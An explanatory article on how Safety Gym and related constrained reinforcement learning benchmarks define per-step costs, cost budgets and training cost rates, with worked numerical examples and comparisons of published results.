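# Indicator costs and cost budgets in Safety Gym and similar reinforcement learning benchmarks

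## Constrained reinforcement learning and the Safety Gym tasks

Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019 for research on safe reinforcement learning. In the simplest kind of task, a small robot named Point drives across a flat floor towards a green circle. Other circles scattered over the floor are hazards. The robot can drive through them without slowing down, but the simulator adds one to a count of costs for every time step it spends inside one. The run ends after 1,000 steps with two scores, one for how well the robot reached its goals and one for how many steps it spent inside hazards.

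The quickest way to a goal often leads through a hazard. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a newer benchmark with its own version of this task, plots the paths of two robots over a single run each. The robot trained on reward alone went straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, while the one trained under a cost limit went around most of them and reached 31. The two paths illustrate the trade-off, but one run each is weak evidence of how much reward is usually lost by avoiding hazards, and the loss can be much larger.

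Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In Safety Gym, the agent is the program that controls the robot. At each time step it receives sensor readings and picks an action, and the environment returns a number called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns readings into actions; in the Safety Gym experiments it is a neural network. An episode is one run from a fresh start to the last step, and the return is the sum of its rewards. During training, the algorithm keeps adjusting the policy to raise the average return. In testing, researchers keep the policy fixed and only measure what it does.

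The difference between training and testing matters for safety because a learner has to try actions before it knows their consequences. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019) trained the simpler robots for 10 million steps (10,000 episodes) and a four-legged one for ten times as long. Unsafe behavior in a simulator harms no one, but the release post, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), describes a factory robot arm that might begin to learn its job by flailing at random near people. Ray and colleagues expected training to move from simulators to the real world, so they count costs throughout training as well as for the finished policy.

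### Robots, tasks and forbidden elements

Safety Gym runs on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and includes three robots. Point moves in the plane and has one control for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards. Car has two independently driven wheels and a third that rolls freely, so it must coordinate both motors even to drive straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, two at the hip and one at the knee, and must learn to walk while it learns the task. The robots sense their own motion, and simulated lidar detects the objects around them, with a separate sensor for each kind of object.

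Each robot can be given any of three tasks. In Goal, it drives to a series of positions. In Button, it presses whichever of several buttons is highlighted. In Push, it moves a box into a goal area. Besides the reward for finishing, each task gives ongoing rewards for progress, such as getting closer to the goal, so that an untrained agent can start learning long before it first succeeds.

The robot can incur a cost from five kinds of element. Hazards are the flat circles from the opening example. Vases are small blocks that represent fragile objects, and the robot incurs a cost if it touches or moves one. Pillars are rigid and do not move. Gremlins move quickly, so the robot has to avoid them. Wrong buttons appear only in the Button task, where they look like goals and sometimes are goals. By default, the cost is an indicator, equal to 1 on a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

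The benchmark tasks come at two densities, level 1 and level 2:

| Task | What earns the reward | What costs at level 1 | What costs at level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reaching a series of goal positions | Hazards | More hazards, and vases |
| Button | Pressing the highlighted button | Hazards, gremlins, wrong buttons | More hazards and gremlins, wrong buttons |
| Push | Moving a box to a series of goal positions | Hazards | More hazards, and pillars |

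The 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two densities. Nine more, at level 0, have no constraints, and researchers use them to check that an algorithm can learn the task. At level 1, the Goal floor also holds a vase and the Push floor a pillar, which the robot may hit without incurring a cost. An object in Safety Gym is unsafe only if whoever configured the environment attached a cost to it.

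Ray and colleagues had the simulator generate a new layout at the start of every episode to stop an algorithm from memorising one safe route. The policy has to use its sensor readings to navigate an unfamiliar layout. Its average cost is therefore an average over many layouts, some more crowded along the robot's path than others.

Most current work uses a successor to Safety Gym. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the suite after the software link between Safety Gym and MuJoCo lost support in 2021. It added robots, speed-limit tasks and multi-agent tasks, and made the original's rudimentary camera input more realistic. Tomilin and colleagues call it the most widely used benchmark of its kind. Their own CRAX and the older Bullet-Safety-Gym belong to the same family of benchmarks.

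### The constrained decision problem

Safety Gym scores each episode separately on reward and cost, and uses the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) to define the best policy. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and a reward. A CMDP adds one or more cost functions, separate from the reward, and a limit for each. A policy is feasible if it keeps every expected cost within its limit, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return.

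Ray and colleagues fold all the forbidden elements into a single cost. Write J_r for the expected return of a policy and J_c for its expected episode cost, the sum of costs over one episode averaged over episodes. With a cost budget d, the problem is:

maximise J_r subject to J_c ≤ d

Ray and colleagues set the cost budget d to 25 in their experiments. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy can be feasible even if a single episode exceeds the budget. The CMDP framework also allows stricter limits. Ray and colleagues mention several that they did not use in the benchmark, including a cap on the probability that an episode's cost passes a given level and a separate limit for every state. Ji and colleagues and Tomilin and colleagues both give later steps less weight by discounting costs in J_c, but Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted sums when they compare algorithms.

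Learning algorithms are good at maximising one number and have no direct way to obey a side condition. The standard remedy is the Lagrangian, which merges both quantities into one:

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

The multiplier λ sets how much is deducted from the return for each unit of average cost above the budget. The same amount is added for each unit below it. Cost has no effect when λ is zero and outweighs almost everything else when λ is very large. Training searches for the policy that maximizes the expression, while a separate rule raises λ when the policy is over budget and lowers it when the policy is under budget.

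A small example with invented numbers shows what the price does. Suppose that only three policies exist and that the budget is 25. Policy A is reckless, with a return of 20 and a cost of 60. Policy B has a return of 15 and a cost of exactly 25. Policy C is timid and has a return of 10 and a cost of 5. The constrained problem has an obvious solution, B, since A is over budget and C earns less. The Lagrangian scores are:

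| Price λ | A | B | C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.5 | 15 | 12 | A |
| 0.2 | 13 | 15 | 14 | B |
| 0.3 | 9.5 | 15 | 16 | C |

Policy B scores highest only when the penalty per unit of cost is between about 0.14 and 0.25. That range depends on the returns and costs of the available policies, which nobody knows before training, so it can't be worked out from the cost budget of 25.

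### Why a constraint and not a fixed penalty

The usual alternative is to multiply the cost by a fixed penalty coefficient, subtract the result from the reward, and train as normal. OpenAI's post illustrates the problem with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, the car can earn more by driving recklessly. With a constraint, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets it.

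Ray and colleagues make the same point more formally, arguing that no formula a designer could check before training converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty. A penalty that is too small produces an unsafe policy, and one that is too large may keep the agent from learning anything. They add that a fixed penalty does not address safety during training, even if the final policy is safe. A constraint only partly solves this last problem. It specifies a requirement for training, but the algorithm still has to meet it, and Ray and colleagues concede that standard methods of the kind they tested must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

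The tuning problem has since appeared well outside robotics. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements throughout deep learning. In one test, a classifier had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or below, the other six pushed it to 75% or more, and none matched the 70% target. An adjusting multiplier, with its step size taken from the same 20 values, matched it 15 times. They grant that a finer search might have found a penalty that works, but object that each attempt requires a full training run.

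Sometimes no penalty selects the best policy within the budget. Suppose policy B in the example returned 12 instead of 15. B would still be the best of the three within the budget, but no penalty per unit of cost would give it the highest score. A scores highest when the penalty is below about 0.18, and C scores highest when it is above that. The difficulty is a little milder for robot policies because the budget applies to an average. A policy that behaved like A in 36% of episodes and like C in the rest would also have an average cost of 25, and would return 13.6. A fixed penalty still could not select that mixture, because at the penalty where A and C tie, every mixture of the two has the same score.

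In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues compared two versions of PPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, on robot tasks. One subtracted costs from the reward, and the other, PPO-Lagrangian, weighted costs by a multiplier that adjusted during training. They called a policy safe if its average episode cost stayed below 25. The subtracting version was safe in seven of eight tasks at the easiest level, three at the middle level and two at the hardest. PPO-Lagrangian was safe in seven, eight and eight. Tuning the penalty separately for each task might have closed some of the gap, but constraints are meant to avoid that work. PPO-Lagrangian had the highest return among safe policies in only two of the 24 combinations of task and level. The evidence therefore supports using constraints to keep costs within a stated limit, but it is much weaker on whether they produce good policies.

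Ray and colleagues also argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which reducing cost further "no longer makes the system meaningfully or usefully safer". The budget d marks that point. This is why they prefer constraints to multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats reward and cost as two goals to trade off and has no standard equivalent of the budget.

The claim fits a speed limit or a noise limit well, but it fits collisions with people badly, because each one avoided is worth having and the only sensible saturation point is zero. Ray and colleagues describe the threshold as a setting that a human selects, and whether 25 steps inside a circle is harmless depends on what the circle stands for. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which proposes a training method for hard constraints, sets the budget to zero on Safety-Gymnasium's level 2 tasks. Even the original paper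 gives some weight to cost below the budget. When two policies both meet the constraint and earn the same return, it ranks the one with the lower cost over training higher.

Ray and colleagues themselves raise a more basic criticism, that constraints just move the problem of specifying what the agent should do into the cost function. People who work on alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends, worry that a reward function can look right and still reward the wrong thing. Somebody also has to write the cost function for a constrained agent, and if it omits a danger, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still be unsafe.

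They do not deny that a bad cost function gives a bad agent, but they reply that constraints are compatible with methods that learn objectives from human judgements, because any method that can learn a reward function from people can also learn a cost function. They conjecture that separating what to do from what not to do makes this learning easier. A cost for striking a human applies whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for assembling another.

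That last argument is plausible, but the 2019 experiments do not test it. All their cost functions are hand-written, and the paper leaves transfer between tasks and learning from human preferences to future work. Safety Gym can show whether a training method respects a specified cost, but someone must still decide what incurs a cost, as the level 1 vase, which incurs none, illustrates. In his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Achiam writes that the benchmark is useful for judging a learning procedure but not the safety of a system meant for the real world, and that its hazards are "crude representations" of those that arise in robotics.

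## How an unsafe contact becomes a cost of one

Safety Gym computes the cost of each time step after simulating the physics. The policy picks an action, MuJoCo moves the robot and any loose objects, and the environment checks the result for unsafe interactions. It then returns to the training program the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary called info, which holds the costs. Because the costs are separate from the reward, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can run in Safety Gym unchanged, but it will learn as though the hazards were not there.

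### From contacts to a single number

Vases, pillars, gremlins and buttons are solid, so the simulator registers a physical contact when the robot touches one. A hazard is a circle that nothing can collide with, so the simulator instead checks whether the robot's distance from the centre is smaller than the radius.

Each kind of constrained element has its own entry in the dictionary, such as cost_hazards, and Ray and colleagues note that some have several. The vase is probably one of these, since the robot can incur a cost by touching or moving it.

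The Safety Gym README, mirrored on Ecosyste.ms, gives an example with a car robot, four hazards and four vases, in which the user switches on only the constraint for hazards. The dictionary contains a cost for hazards and a total cost, but no entry for vases.

The last stage combines the separate costs of a time step, k₁, k₂ and so on, into one number c. Safety Gym offers two ways of doing this:

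- Sum: c = k₁ + k₂ + …
- Indicator: c = 1 if any of the costs is nonzero, and c = 0 otherwise

All the benchmark tasks use the indicator, so an unsafe interaction costs 1 "regardless of source", as Ray and colleagues put it.

If no cost is negative, a program gets the same result whether it adds the costs and tests if the total is above zero or tests if any single cost is above zero. The result changes only if the program converts each cost to 0 or 1 and then adds them, because a step can then cost 2 or more, which the benchmark's definition rules out.

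### One step under three rules

Suppose that a hazard has a radius of 0.2 and that the robot is 0.15 from its centre, so it is 0.05 inside the edge. On the same step it touches a vase. With these invented numbers, three plausible rules give three different costs:

| Rule | Hazard | Vase | Cost of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator for all kinds (Safety Gym's benchmark) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of one indicator per kind | 1 | 1 | 2 |
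| Sum, with the hazard cost equal to the depth inside the circle | 0.05 | 1 | 1.05 |

The choice of cost rule can decide whether a policy meets its budget. For example, a policy might spend an average of 12 steps per episode only in a hazard, 6 only touching a vase and 5 doing both. Its average cost is 23 under the single indicator and 28 under the sum of indicators, so with a budget of 25 it is feasible only under the single indicator. If the hazard cost were instead the robot's depth inside the hazard, and that depth were always 0.05, the sum would average 11.85, with each step touching a vase still costing 1.

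The first two rules give the same result where only one kind of element has a cost, as in the level 1 Goal and Push tasks. They can differ in the Button tasks and at level 2, where several kinds of element have costs. A depth rule would change the totals at every level with hazards.

Descriptions of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor suite, can leave the size of a cost unclear. Ji and colleagues list the events that incur a cost, such as entering a hazard or touching a pillar, but not the amount. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) propose a method that adjusts the budget during training, and test it on Safety-Gymnasium. They describe the hazard cost in the level 1 Goal task as proportional to the robot's distance from the edge of the zone, and the cost of crossing a boundary in the Circle task as constant. They set the budget to 25 in both tasks.

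Their figures imply very different numbers of steps inside hazards under the two readings. With their method, the Point robot had an average cost of 26.72 on the Goal task. If each step inside a hazard costs 1, that is about 27 steps per episode. If each step costs the depth inside a circle of radius 0.2, no step can cost more than 0.2, so a total of 26.72 takes at least 134 steps.

Both descriptions could still be accurate. The environment may calculate a depth first and then replace any positive value with 1, in which case Ma and colleagues described the depth rather than the cost the algorithm received. This seems the more likely explanation, because Safety-Gymnasium took its Goal task from Safety Gym, where the indicator is the default. But they don't mention this last step in their description of the task, and an average cost alone isn't enough to show which cost was used. One can check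 directly by placing the robot just inside a hazard and reading the cost the environment returns, then doing the same with the robot touching a vase.

In the suite's speed-limit tasks, the environment probably compares the robot's speed with a limit, rather than using the speed itself as the cost. Ji and colleagues write that the cost is the Euclidean norm of the robot's velocity in the plane, which is its speed. If that were literally true, a robot moving at a speed of 1 would use up a budget of 25 in 25 steps without ever exceeding the limit. Tomilin and colleagues, who built a matching task for CRAX, instead treat Safety-Gymnasium's version as a standard walking robot plus a speed threshold, which is 2.62 for the Ant robot.

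According to its *Cost Function* documentation page, the MASA-Safe-RL toolkit allows both binary and graded costs and lets users decide what they mean, provided the meaning stays the same across episodes and evaluation. By convention, some of the toolkit's components count a cost as a violation only if it is above 0.5. They would treat a hazard cost of 0.05 as safe, although Safety Gym's test treats any nonzero cost as unsafe. Comparing cost totals from two papers therefore requires first knowing how each assigns a cost to a single step.

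### Why use an indicator

An indicator lets designers set a limit before training. The CMDP framework still requires someone to define the cost functions and thresholds. To make this easier, Roy and colleagues restrict the costs to indicator functions in Ubisoft's *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

The arithmetic shows why this helps. The expected value of an indicator is the probability that it equals 1. If p_t is the probability that step t is unsafe, then for an episode of T steps:

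J_c = p₁ + p₂ + … + p_T

Dividing J_c by T gives the expected share of unsafe steps. A limit of 2.5% of the time inside a hazard, for example, becomes a budget of 25 for an episode of 1,000 steps, and a designer can calculate this without training a policy.

A graded cost that grows with depth requires the designer to choose a unit and a weight before the budget has any meaning, and doubling the weight means doubling the budget to keep the same limit. A total of 25 could come from a long time near the edge or a short time near the centre. The indicator avoids this ambiguity by ignoring depth, so a graze and a direct hit have the same cost.

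Someone using an indicator cost must still choose the boundary between safe and unsafe, such as the radius of a circle or a speed limit. An engineer can discuss these physical quantities without knowing anything about the learning algorithm, which is an advantage over a penalty weight. However, a badly placed boundary gives a misleading count.

Combining all the costs into one indicator is a separate decision. Roy and colleagues report that the usual Lagrangian method can become unstable and inefficient with several constraints, so a single constraint makes training easier. But with a single budget, researchers cannot limit contact with gremlins more strictly than contact with hazards. Safety Gym also returns the separate costs, so researchers can set a budget for each kind.

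Ma and colleagues did use separate budgets when they trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk at a commanded velocity. They gave it eight costs, each with a budget of 2, for quantities such as vertical speed, joint torque and the tilt of its body. Each cost is a smoothed version of an indicator:

B(x) = ½ [1 + erf((x − b)/σ)]

Here x is the measured quantity, b is its limit, σ sets how gradual the change is, and erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The cost is close to 0 well below the limit, about 0.08 at one σ below it, exactly 0.5 at the limit, and close to 1 well above it. The robot therefore incurs a small cost just before it breaks the rule, and the total remains roughly a count of unsafe steps. A very small σ would turn the function back into an ordinary indicator.

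### What a learner gets from an indicator

An ordinary indicator cost is zero whether the robot is a centimetre outside a hazard or on the far side of the floor, so it gives no warning as the robot approaches. Constrained algorithms partly make up for this by estimating future costs, so they can learn that a position near a hazard often leads to a cost. But they have to learn these estimates from actual violations, which become rarer as the policy improves.

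In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) examined a budget of zero by training PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) on Safety Gym tasks. CPO solves a small constrained problem at every policy update instead of adjusting a multiplier. Both algorithms brought the average episode cost down to about 0.5 when the budget was 0.5, but neither reached zero when the budget was zero, even after training had levelled off.

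A budget of zero is much stricter than a small positive one. A budget of 0.5 permits an average of one unsafe step every two episodes. Because these costs cannot be negative, their average can be zero only if no step is unsafe. With a budget of zero, a constraint on the average is therefore equivalent to a constraint on every state, as He and colleagues point out.

He et al. first tried a stricter budget than they needed, setting it below zero. No policy can meet such a budget, so every CPO update aims only to reduce cost and ignores reward. CPO came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but its reward dropped sharply. PPO-Lagrangian did no better with a negative budget than with a budget of zero. He et al. explain that a negative budget leaves its penalty about the same. With a budget of zero, the multiplier already cannot fall, because the cost is never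 negative.

Next, they suspected that the indicator was too sparse, a familiar problem with rewards that an agent receives only on success. They replaced it with costs based on d_t, the distance to the nearest forbidden element at step t, and tried three versions:

| Cost at step t | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Distance lost since the last step, or 0 if the robot moved away | Zero violations, poor reward | Nearly zero violations, satisfactory reward |
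| Change in distance, negative if the robot moved away | Violations remained | Violations remained |
| 1 if the robot did not move away, otherwise 0 | Zero violations, very poor reward | Nearly zero violations, very poor reward |

Simple arithmetic shows why the second version fails. Without discounting, the changes in distance cancel out over an episode, so the total is the first distance minus the last. A robot that drives into a hazard and out again has the same total as one that stayed away, provided both start and finish at the same distances. He and colleagues give the more general explanation that negative costs make a budget of zero meaningless. The third version has the opposite fault, because as they write the formula, even a robot that stands still incurs a cost on every step.

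None of the hand-made costs tested gave both zero violations and good reward with both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, so AutoCost automates the search. It adds a second, learned cost to the original one. A neural network with 41 parameters calculates this cost from the lidar readings for the relevant obstacle. The search begins with 50 random networks. For each network, each algorithm trains a policy on the sum of the two costs, and the search ranks the networks by how much of the original cost the trained policies still incur. It keeps the best tenth, randomly alters their parameters to produce the next generation, and repeats. Once more than a tenth of the networks reach zero violations, it chooses among those by reward.

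No network in the first generation reached zero, but later generations contained more and more that did. He and colleagues ran the search with the Point robot on a Goal task with hazards. It took 54 hours, against about 4 hours for an ordinary experiment on one task. They then tested the best network on other tasks with a budget of zero and five random seeds, which are repeat runs from different random starting points:

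- With Point, both algorithms reached zero violations on the original task and on three that the search had not used, which involved pillars or pushing a box. Neither did so with the original cost alone.
- With Car, both reached zero violations.
- With Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations. CPO did not, and it failed to earn any meaningful reward with or without the added cost.

The results are good but fall short of the abstract's claim of zero violations "in all environments". The added cost also lowered both algorithms' reward in the tests with Point.

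When He and colleagues mapped the trained network's output around a hazard, the cost was high in a band just outside the circle, so the added cost works as a safety margin. To test whether the search was worthwhile, they also enlarged the margin by hand. A margin three times as wide eliminated violations too, but with much lower reward. They object that setting the margin by hand requires knowing the hazard's size and the robot's distance from it, whereas the network needs only lidar, but the designer of a simulator knows both. The experiment gives good evidence that adding a cost before the robot enters a hazard prevents violations, and weaker evidence that finding the right cost requires an evolutionary search.

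In the training curves, neither algorithm ever met its budget of zero. The budget applied to the sum of the original and the added cost, and only the original cost reached zero. The remaining violations took place in the margin, where the benchmark does not count them. He and colleagues had made the failure harmless, but they had not solved the underlying difficulty with zero budgets.

Their appendix gives the hazard cost as the depth inside the circle, the same form that Ma and colleagues describe, while contact with a pillar has a cost of exactly 1. If the training runs used the depth formula without reducing the result to 0 or 1, the hazard experiments did not test a true indicator. The argument about sparse costs still holds, because the depth cost and the indicator are both zero outside the hazard, and the pillar tasks gave the same result with a cost of 0 or 1.

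Zero budgets are still a research problem, and *SB-TRPO* (2025) addresses them by changing the training method instead of the cost. The paper does not test AutoCost's explanation, so it is still unclear how well learned margins work outside the tasks He and colleagues used. They warn that their network depends on features of Safety Gym and that other algorithms might need a more cautious one.

### Binary and graded costs in CRAX

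CRAX uses both kinds of cost in the same benchmark. The amounts below are for a single step, before each task's own weight:

| Task | What costs | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, Push | Touching a solid hazard | 1 per hazard |
| Goal, Push | Entering a round zone | From 0 at the edge to 1 at the centre |
| Goal, Push | Entering a square zone | 1 per zone |
| Circle | Leaving the permitted area | 1, plus any hazard cost |
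| Velocity | Exceeding the speed limit | 1 by default, or the excess speed |
| Height | Rising above a height limit | Grows in proportion to the excess |
| Pathway | Stepping into a zone | The square of the relative depth, plus a cost for falling |
| Reach | Touching a zone with the robot arm | 1 per zone |
| Lift | Putting a restricted foot on the floor | 1 per foot |

For a round zone of radius r, the cost in Goal and Push is max(0, 1 − distance/r). The robot from the earlier example, 0.15 from the centre of a circle of radius 0.2, incurs a cost of 0.25. If it also touches a solid hazard, the cost for that step is 1.25, because CRAX adds up the costs of all hazards. At the same relative depth, a foot in the Pathway task incurs 0.25², or 0.0625. Tomilin and colleagues chose this form so that entering the edge of a zone incurs a much lower cost than landing in the middle.

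Even with binary costs, the total cost of a step can exceed 1. In the Lift task, a six-legged robot must walk with certain feet off the ground, and at the hardest level it must keep four feet up. A step with all four on the floor has four times the cost of a step with one.

Tomilin and colleagues still apply the same budget of 25 to every task. With all weights set to 1, a robot would reach that budget after 25 steps in contact with one solid hazard, 100 steps a quarter of the way into a round zone in Goal, or 400 steps equally deep in a Pathway zone. Tomilin and colleagues warn that scores in Goal and Push are not comparable with Safety-Gymnasium's, because their version has more goals and denser hazards. The cost formula is another reason the scores are not comparable.

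Graded costs of this kind give a learner some of the information that an indicator cost lacks. Inside a round zone, the cost falls as the robot moves towards the edge, so the learner can tell a better position from a worse one. Outside the zone, the cost is still zero everywhere, so CRAX's depth costs do not provide the early warning that accounted for the improvement in AutoCost. A designer who wants that warning has to add a margin or make the zone larger than the dangerous area.

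## The cost budget, the episode total and the cost rate

The 2019 protocol uses the count of unsafe steps to judge both the finished policy and the training that produced it. During training, Ray and colleagues track the average return J_r and the average episode cost J_c from the constrained problem. They also track the training cost rate ρ_c, which is the total cost so far divided by the number of steps taken.

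J_r and J_c describe the current policy and can rise or fall as it changes. ρ_c covers the whole run, so an unsafe step in the first episode still counts toward it at the end of training. At that point, J_c shows whether the finished policy meets the budget, and ρ_c measures how often the robot acted unsafely during training.

In 2019, researchers had no agreed way to score safety during training. Some earlier papers, including the one that introduced CPO, plotted cost against training time and preferred methods whose curves had fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how often the agent entered a bad state. Ray and colleagues favour counting, and recommend doing it over the whole of training rather than only in separate tests. They call ρ_c a measure of safety regret. In machine learning, regret usually means what a learner loses by not behaving well from the start.

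### Ranking policies

The protocol ranks every policy over budget below every policy within budget, whatever their returns, instead of combining the three scores into one number. If the budget is 25, a policy with a return of 0 and a cost of 0 ranks above one with a return of 20 and a cost of 26.

Between two policies that both meet the budget and trained for the same number of steps, one dominates the other if it has a higher return or a lower training cost rate, ρ_c, and is at least as good on the other score. The comparison ignores the finished policy's average episode cost, J_c, so averaging 5 unsafe steps per episode instead of 24 gives a policy no advantage in itself. Ray and colleagues present these as common rules for guiding discussion and accept that other situations may need different ones.

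Dominance leaves many pairs of policies unranked, because one often has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which runs its experiments in an environment built on Safety Gym, ranks such pairs by cumulative reward divided by cumulative cost. This ratio always gives an order, but it doesn't account for the budget. A policy with a return of 40 and a cost of 40 has a ratio of 1, so it ranks above one with a return of 20 and a cost of 25, which has a ratio of 0.8, even though only the second is within a budget of 25.

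### Twenty-five steps in a thousand

With 1,000-step episodes, the cost rate that matches a budget of 25 is 0.025. More generally, if the average episode lasts T_ep steps, the average episode during training was within budget when:

ρ_c × T_ep ≤ d

With a budget of 25 per 1,000-step episode, a 10-million-step run with Point or Car can contain 250,000 unsafe steps and still meet the budget, and a 100-million-step run with Doggo can contain 2.5 million. This budget and episode length are still in use. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) tests on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with 1,000-step episodes and binary costs, and uses a budget of 25 except for some baselines that prescribe their own.

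Four invented runs of 10 million steps show what the rate registers and what it misses:

| Unsafe steps per episode | Total unsafe steps | ρ_c | Final J_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 throughout | 235,000 | 0.0235 | 23.5 |
| 100 for 1 million steps, then 15 | 235,000 | 0.0235 | 15 |
| 15 for 9 million steps, then 40 | 175,000 | 0.0175 | 40 |
| 100 for 2 million steps, then 15 | 320,000 | 0.0320 | 15 |

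The run that ends at an average of 40 unsafe steps per episode has the lowest cost rate of the four, but it is the only one whose final policy exceeds the budget. Its rate is low because the first 9,000 episodes each stay 10 steps under the budget, a total of 90,000 steps, while the last 1,000 exceed it by only 15,000 steps in total. Anyone who compared the runs by cost rate alone would choose this one.

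The run that starts with an episode cost of 100 for 1 million steps has the same cost rate as the steady run. Its first 1,000 episodes are at four times the budget, but the 9,000 safer episodes that follow bring the average down. If the run spends a second million steps at 100, it fails on cost rate, even though its final policy is no worse.

More training would turn that failing score into a passing one, even though the run would become unsafe more times in total. If it continued for another 7 million steps at 15 unsafe steps per episode, it would add 105,000 unsafe steps, for a total of 425,000 in 17 million steps. ρ_c would then be exactly 0.025, which passes.

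The conversion between 25 and 0.025 also requires episodes to run their full length. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for safe reinforcement learning, includes algorithms that stop an episode when its cost passes the limit. Some of their reported costs are exactly 25.00 for that reason. If such an episode ended after 300 steps, its cost would be 25 but its cost per step would be 0.083, more than three times 0.025. An average cost equal to the budget may therefore be the result of stopping episodes early, and readers need the episode lengths to determine whether it is.

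### The argument for a training cost rate

Ray and colleagues describe their choice of the cost rate as "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They also considered using the total cost of a run or the sum of only the costs above the budget.

If two runs have the same length, the one with the lower cost rate has fewer unsafe steps. Each step counts separately, so a robot that sits in a hazard for ten steps adds ten to the count. A lower rate need not mean fewer unsafe steps when the runs differ in length. *SafeDreamer* (2023), which trains agents that learn a model of their environment, reports results after 2 million steps. At a rate of 0.025, a run of that length contains 50,000 unsafe steps, while a 10-million-step run contains 250,000.

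Ray and colleagues find the cost rate more intuitive than the total and better suited to comparing training runs of different lengths. They concede that the comparison is imperfect when the lengths are very unequal, because a much longer run could "average away" bad behaviour early on. Dividing by the number of steps makes the rate comparable across lengths, but it also means that the rate doesn't measure the amount of harm done. If a paper gives the number of training steps next to ρ_c, a reader can multiply the two to recover the total.

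Ray and colleagues count costs within the budget because, they argue, equal sums of costs typically carry equal risk. If this holds, a measure that ignores costs below the budget leaves out real danger. Runs with 5 and 25 unsafe steps per episode would both score zero on such a measure. But the premise fits poorly with their argument for constraints, which is that reducing cost below the budget brings no meaningful gain in safety. The two positions would be compatible if the budget were a standard for the finished policy and every unsafe step in training counted as a loss, but Ray and colleagues do not spell this out.

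The last advantage of the cost rate given in "Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is a simple test of whether the cost rate times the episode length is within the budget, ρ_c × T_ep ≤ d. This test averages over every policy the algorithm used during training. As the paper acknowledges, a run whose cost swings widely can therefore have the same rate as a steady run, though the swinging run is clearly worse. For example, a run that alternates between 5 and 45 unsafe steps per episode averages 25, so it passes whenever a run with a constant 25 does.

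A measure of the rejected type catches this case. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, set themselves a stricter goal, that every policy during training should be within budget. Their "cost figure of merit" adds up how far the successive policies exceeded it:

Σ max(0, J_c − d)

The sum is over the policy updates in training, with J_c estimated from the training data. The steady run at 25 has an average excess of zero, while the alternating run exceeds the budget by 20 half the time, for an average excess of 10. Of the two runs in the table above with a rate of 0.0235, the steady one has no excess, and the one that started at 100 exceeded the budget by 75 in each of its first 1,000 episodes.

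Joshua Achiam is an author of both papers, and Achiam's thesis repeats the defence of the cost rate in one chapter and uses the figure of merit in the next. These choices are more consistent than they look because the measures have different uses. The rate better measures how much unsafe behaviour took place, while the figure of merit better measures how well an algorithm kept to its limit. Both come from the same record of costs, so a paper could report both with almost no extra work.

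### Two quantities called "cost rate"

Later papers use "cost rate" for two different things. In Ray and colleagues' sense it covers all of training. It can also mean the cost per step of a test episode, which is J_c divided by the episode length. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, define both, calling the training figure the total cost rate and the test figure the episodic cost rate. They compared five safe learning methods and one unconstrained method on six tasks with binary costs, using five random seeds. Some of their results differ greatly between the two rates:

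| Task and method | Test episodes | All of training |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilization, Recovery RL | 0.10% | 16.63% |
| Stabilization, unconstrained | 12.89% | 20.01% |
| SpeedLimit, Lagrangian | 27.17% | 8.01% |
| SpeedLimit, unconstrained | 95.34% | 62.56% |
| Safety Gym goal task, Lagrangian | 2.47% | 4.31% |

In the Stabilization task, the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart without letting it swing too fast. Recovery RL trains a second policy that takes over when the main policy's next action looks too risky. The finished agent was almost never unsafe (0.10%), but training it involved nearly as many unsafe steps (16.63%) as training with no constraint. The training figure matters to anyone who plans to train on real equipment, while the finished agent's figure matters to those who train in a simulator and use only the finished policy.

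In SpeedLimit, by contrast, the finished policy was less safe than the training average. A four-legged robot must run without exceeding 1.5 metres per second, and the Lagrangian method's finished policy was unsafe 27.17% of the time, more than three times its average of 8.01% over training. This is probably because an untrained robot is too slow to break the limit, so early training adds many safe steps to the average. The unconstrained method shows the same pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the 27.17% figure is 14 points either way, but even its lower end is above 8.01%.

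On the Safety Gym task, the Lagrangian method would narrowly meet a budget of 25 per 1,000 steps, or 2.5%, if judged by its cost rate in testing, but would miss it if judged by its rate over training. Zhang and colleagues wanted finished policies with no cost at all, rather than costs within that budget, and state that they were not trying to prevent every violation during training.

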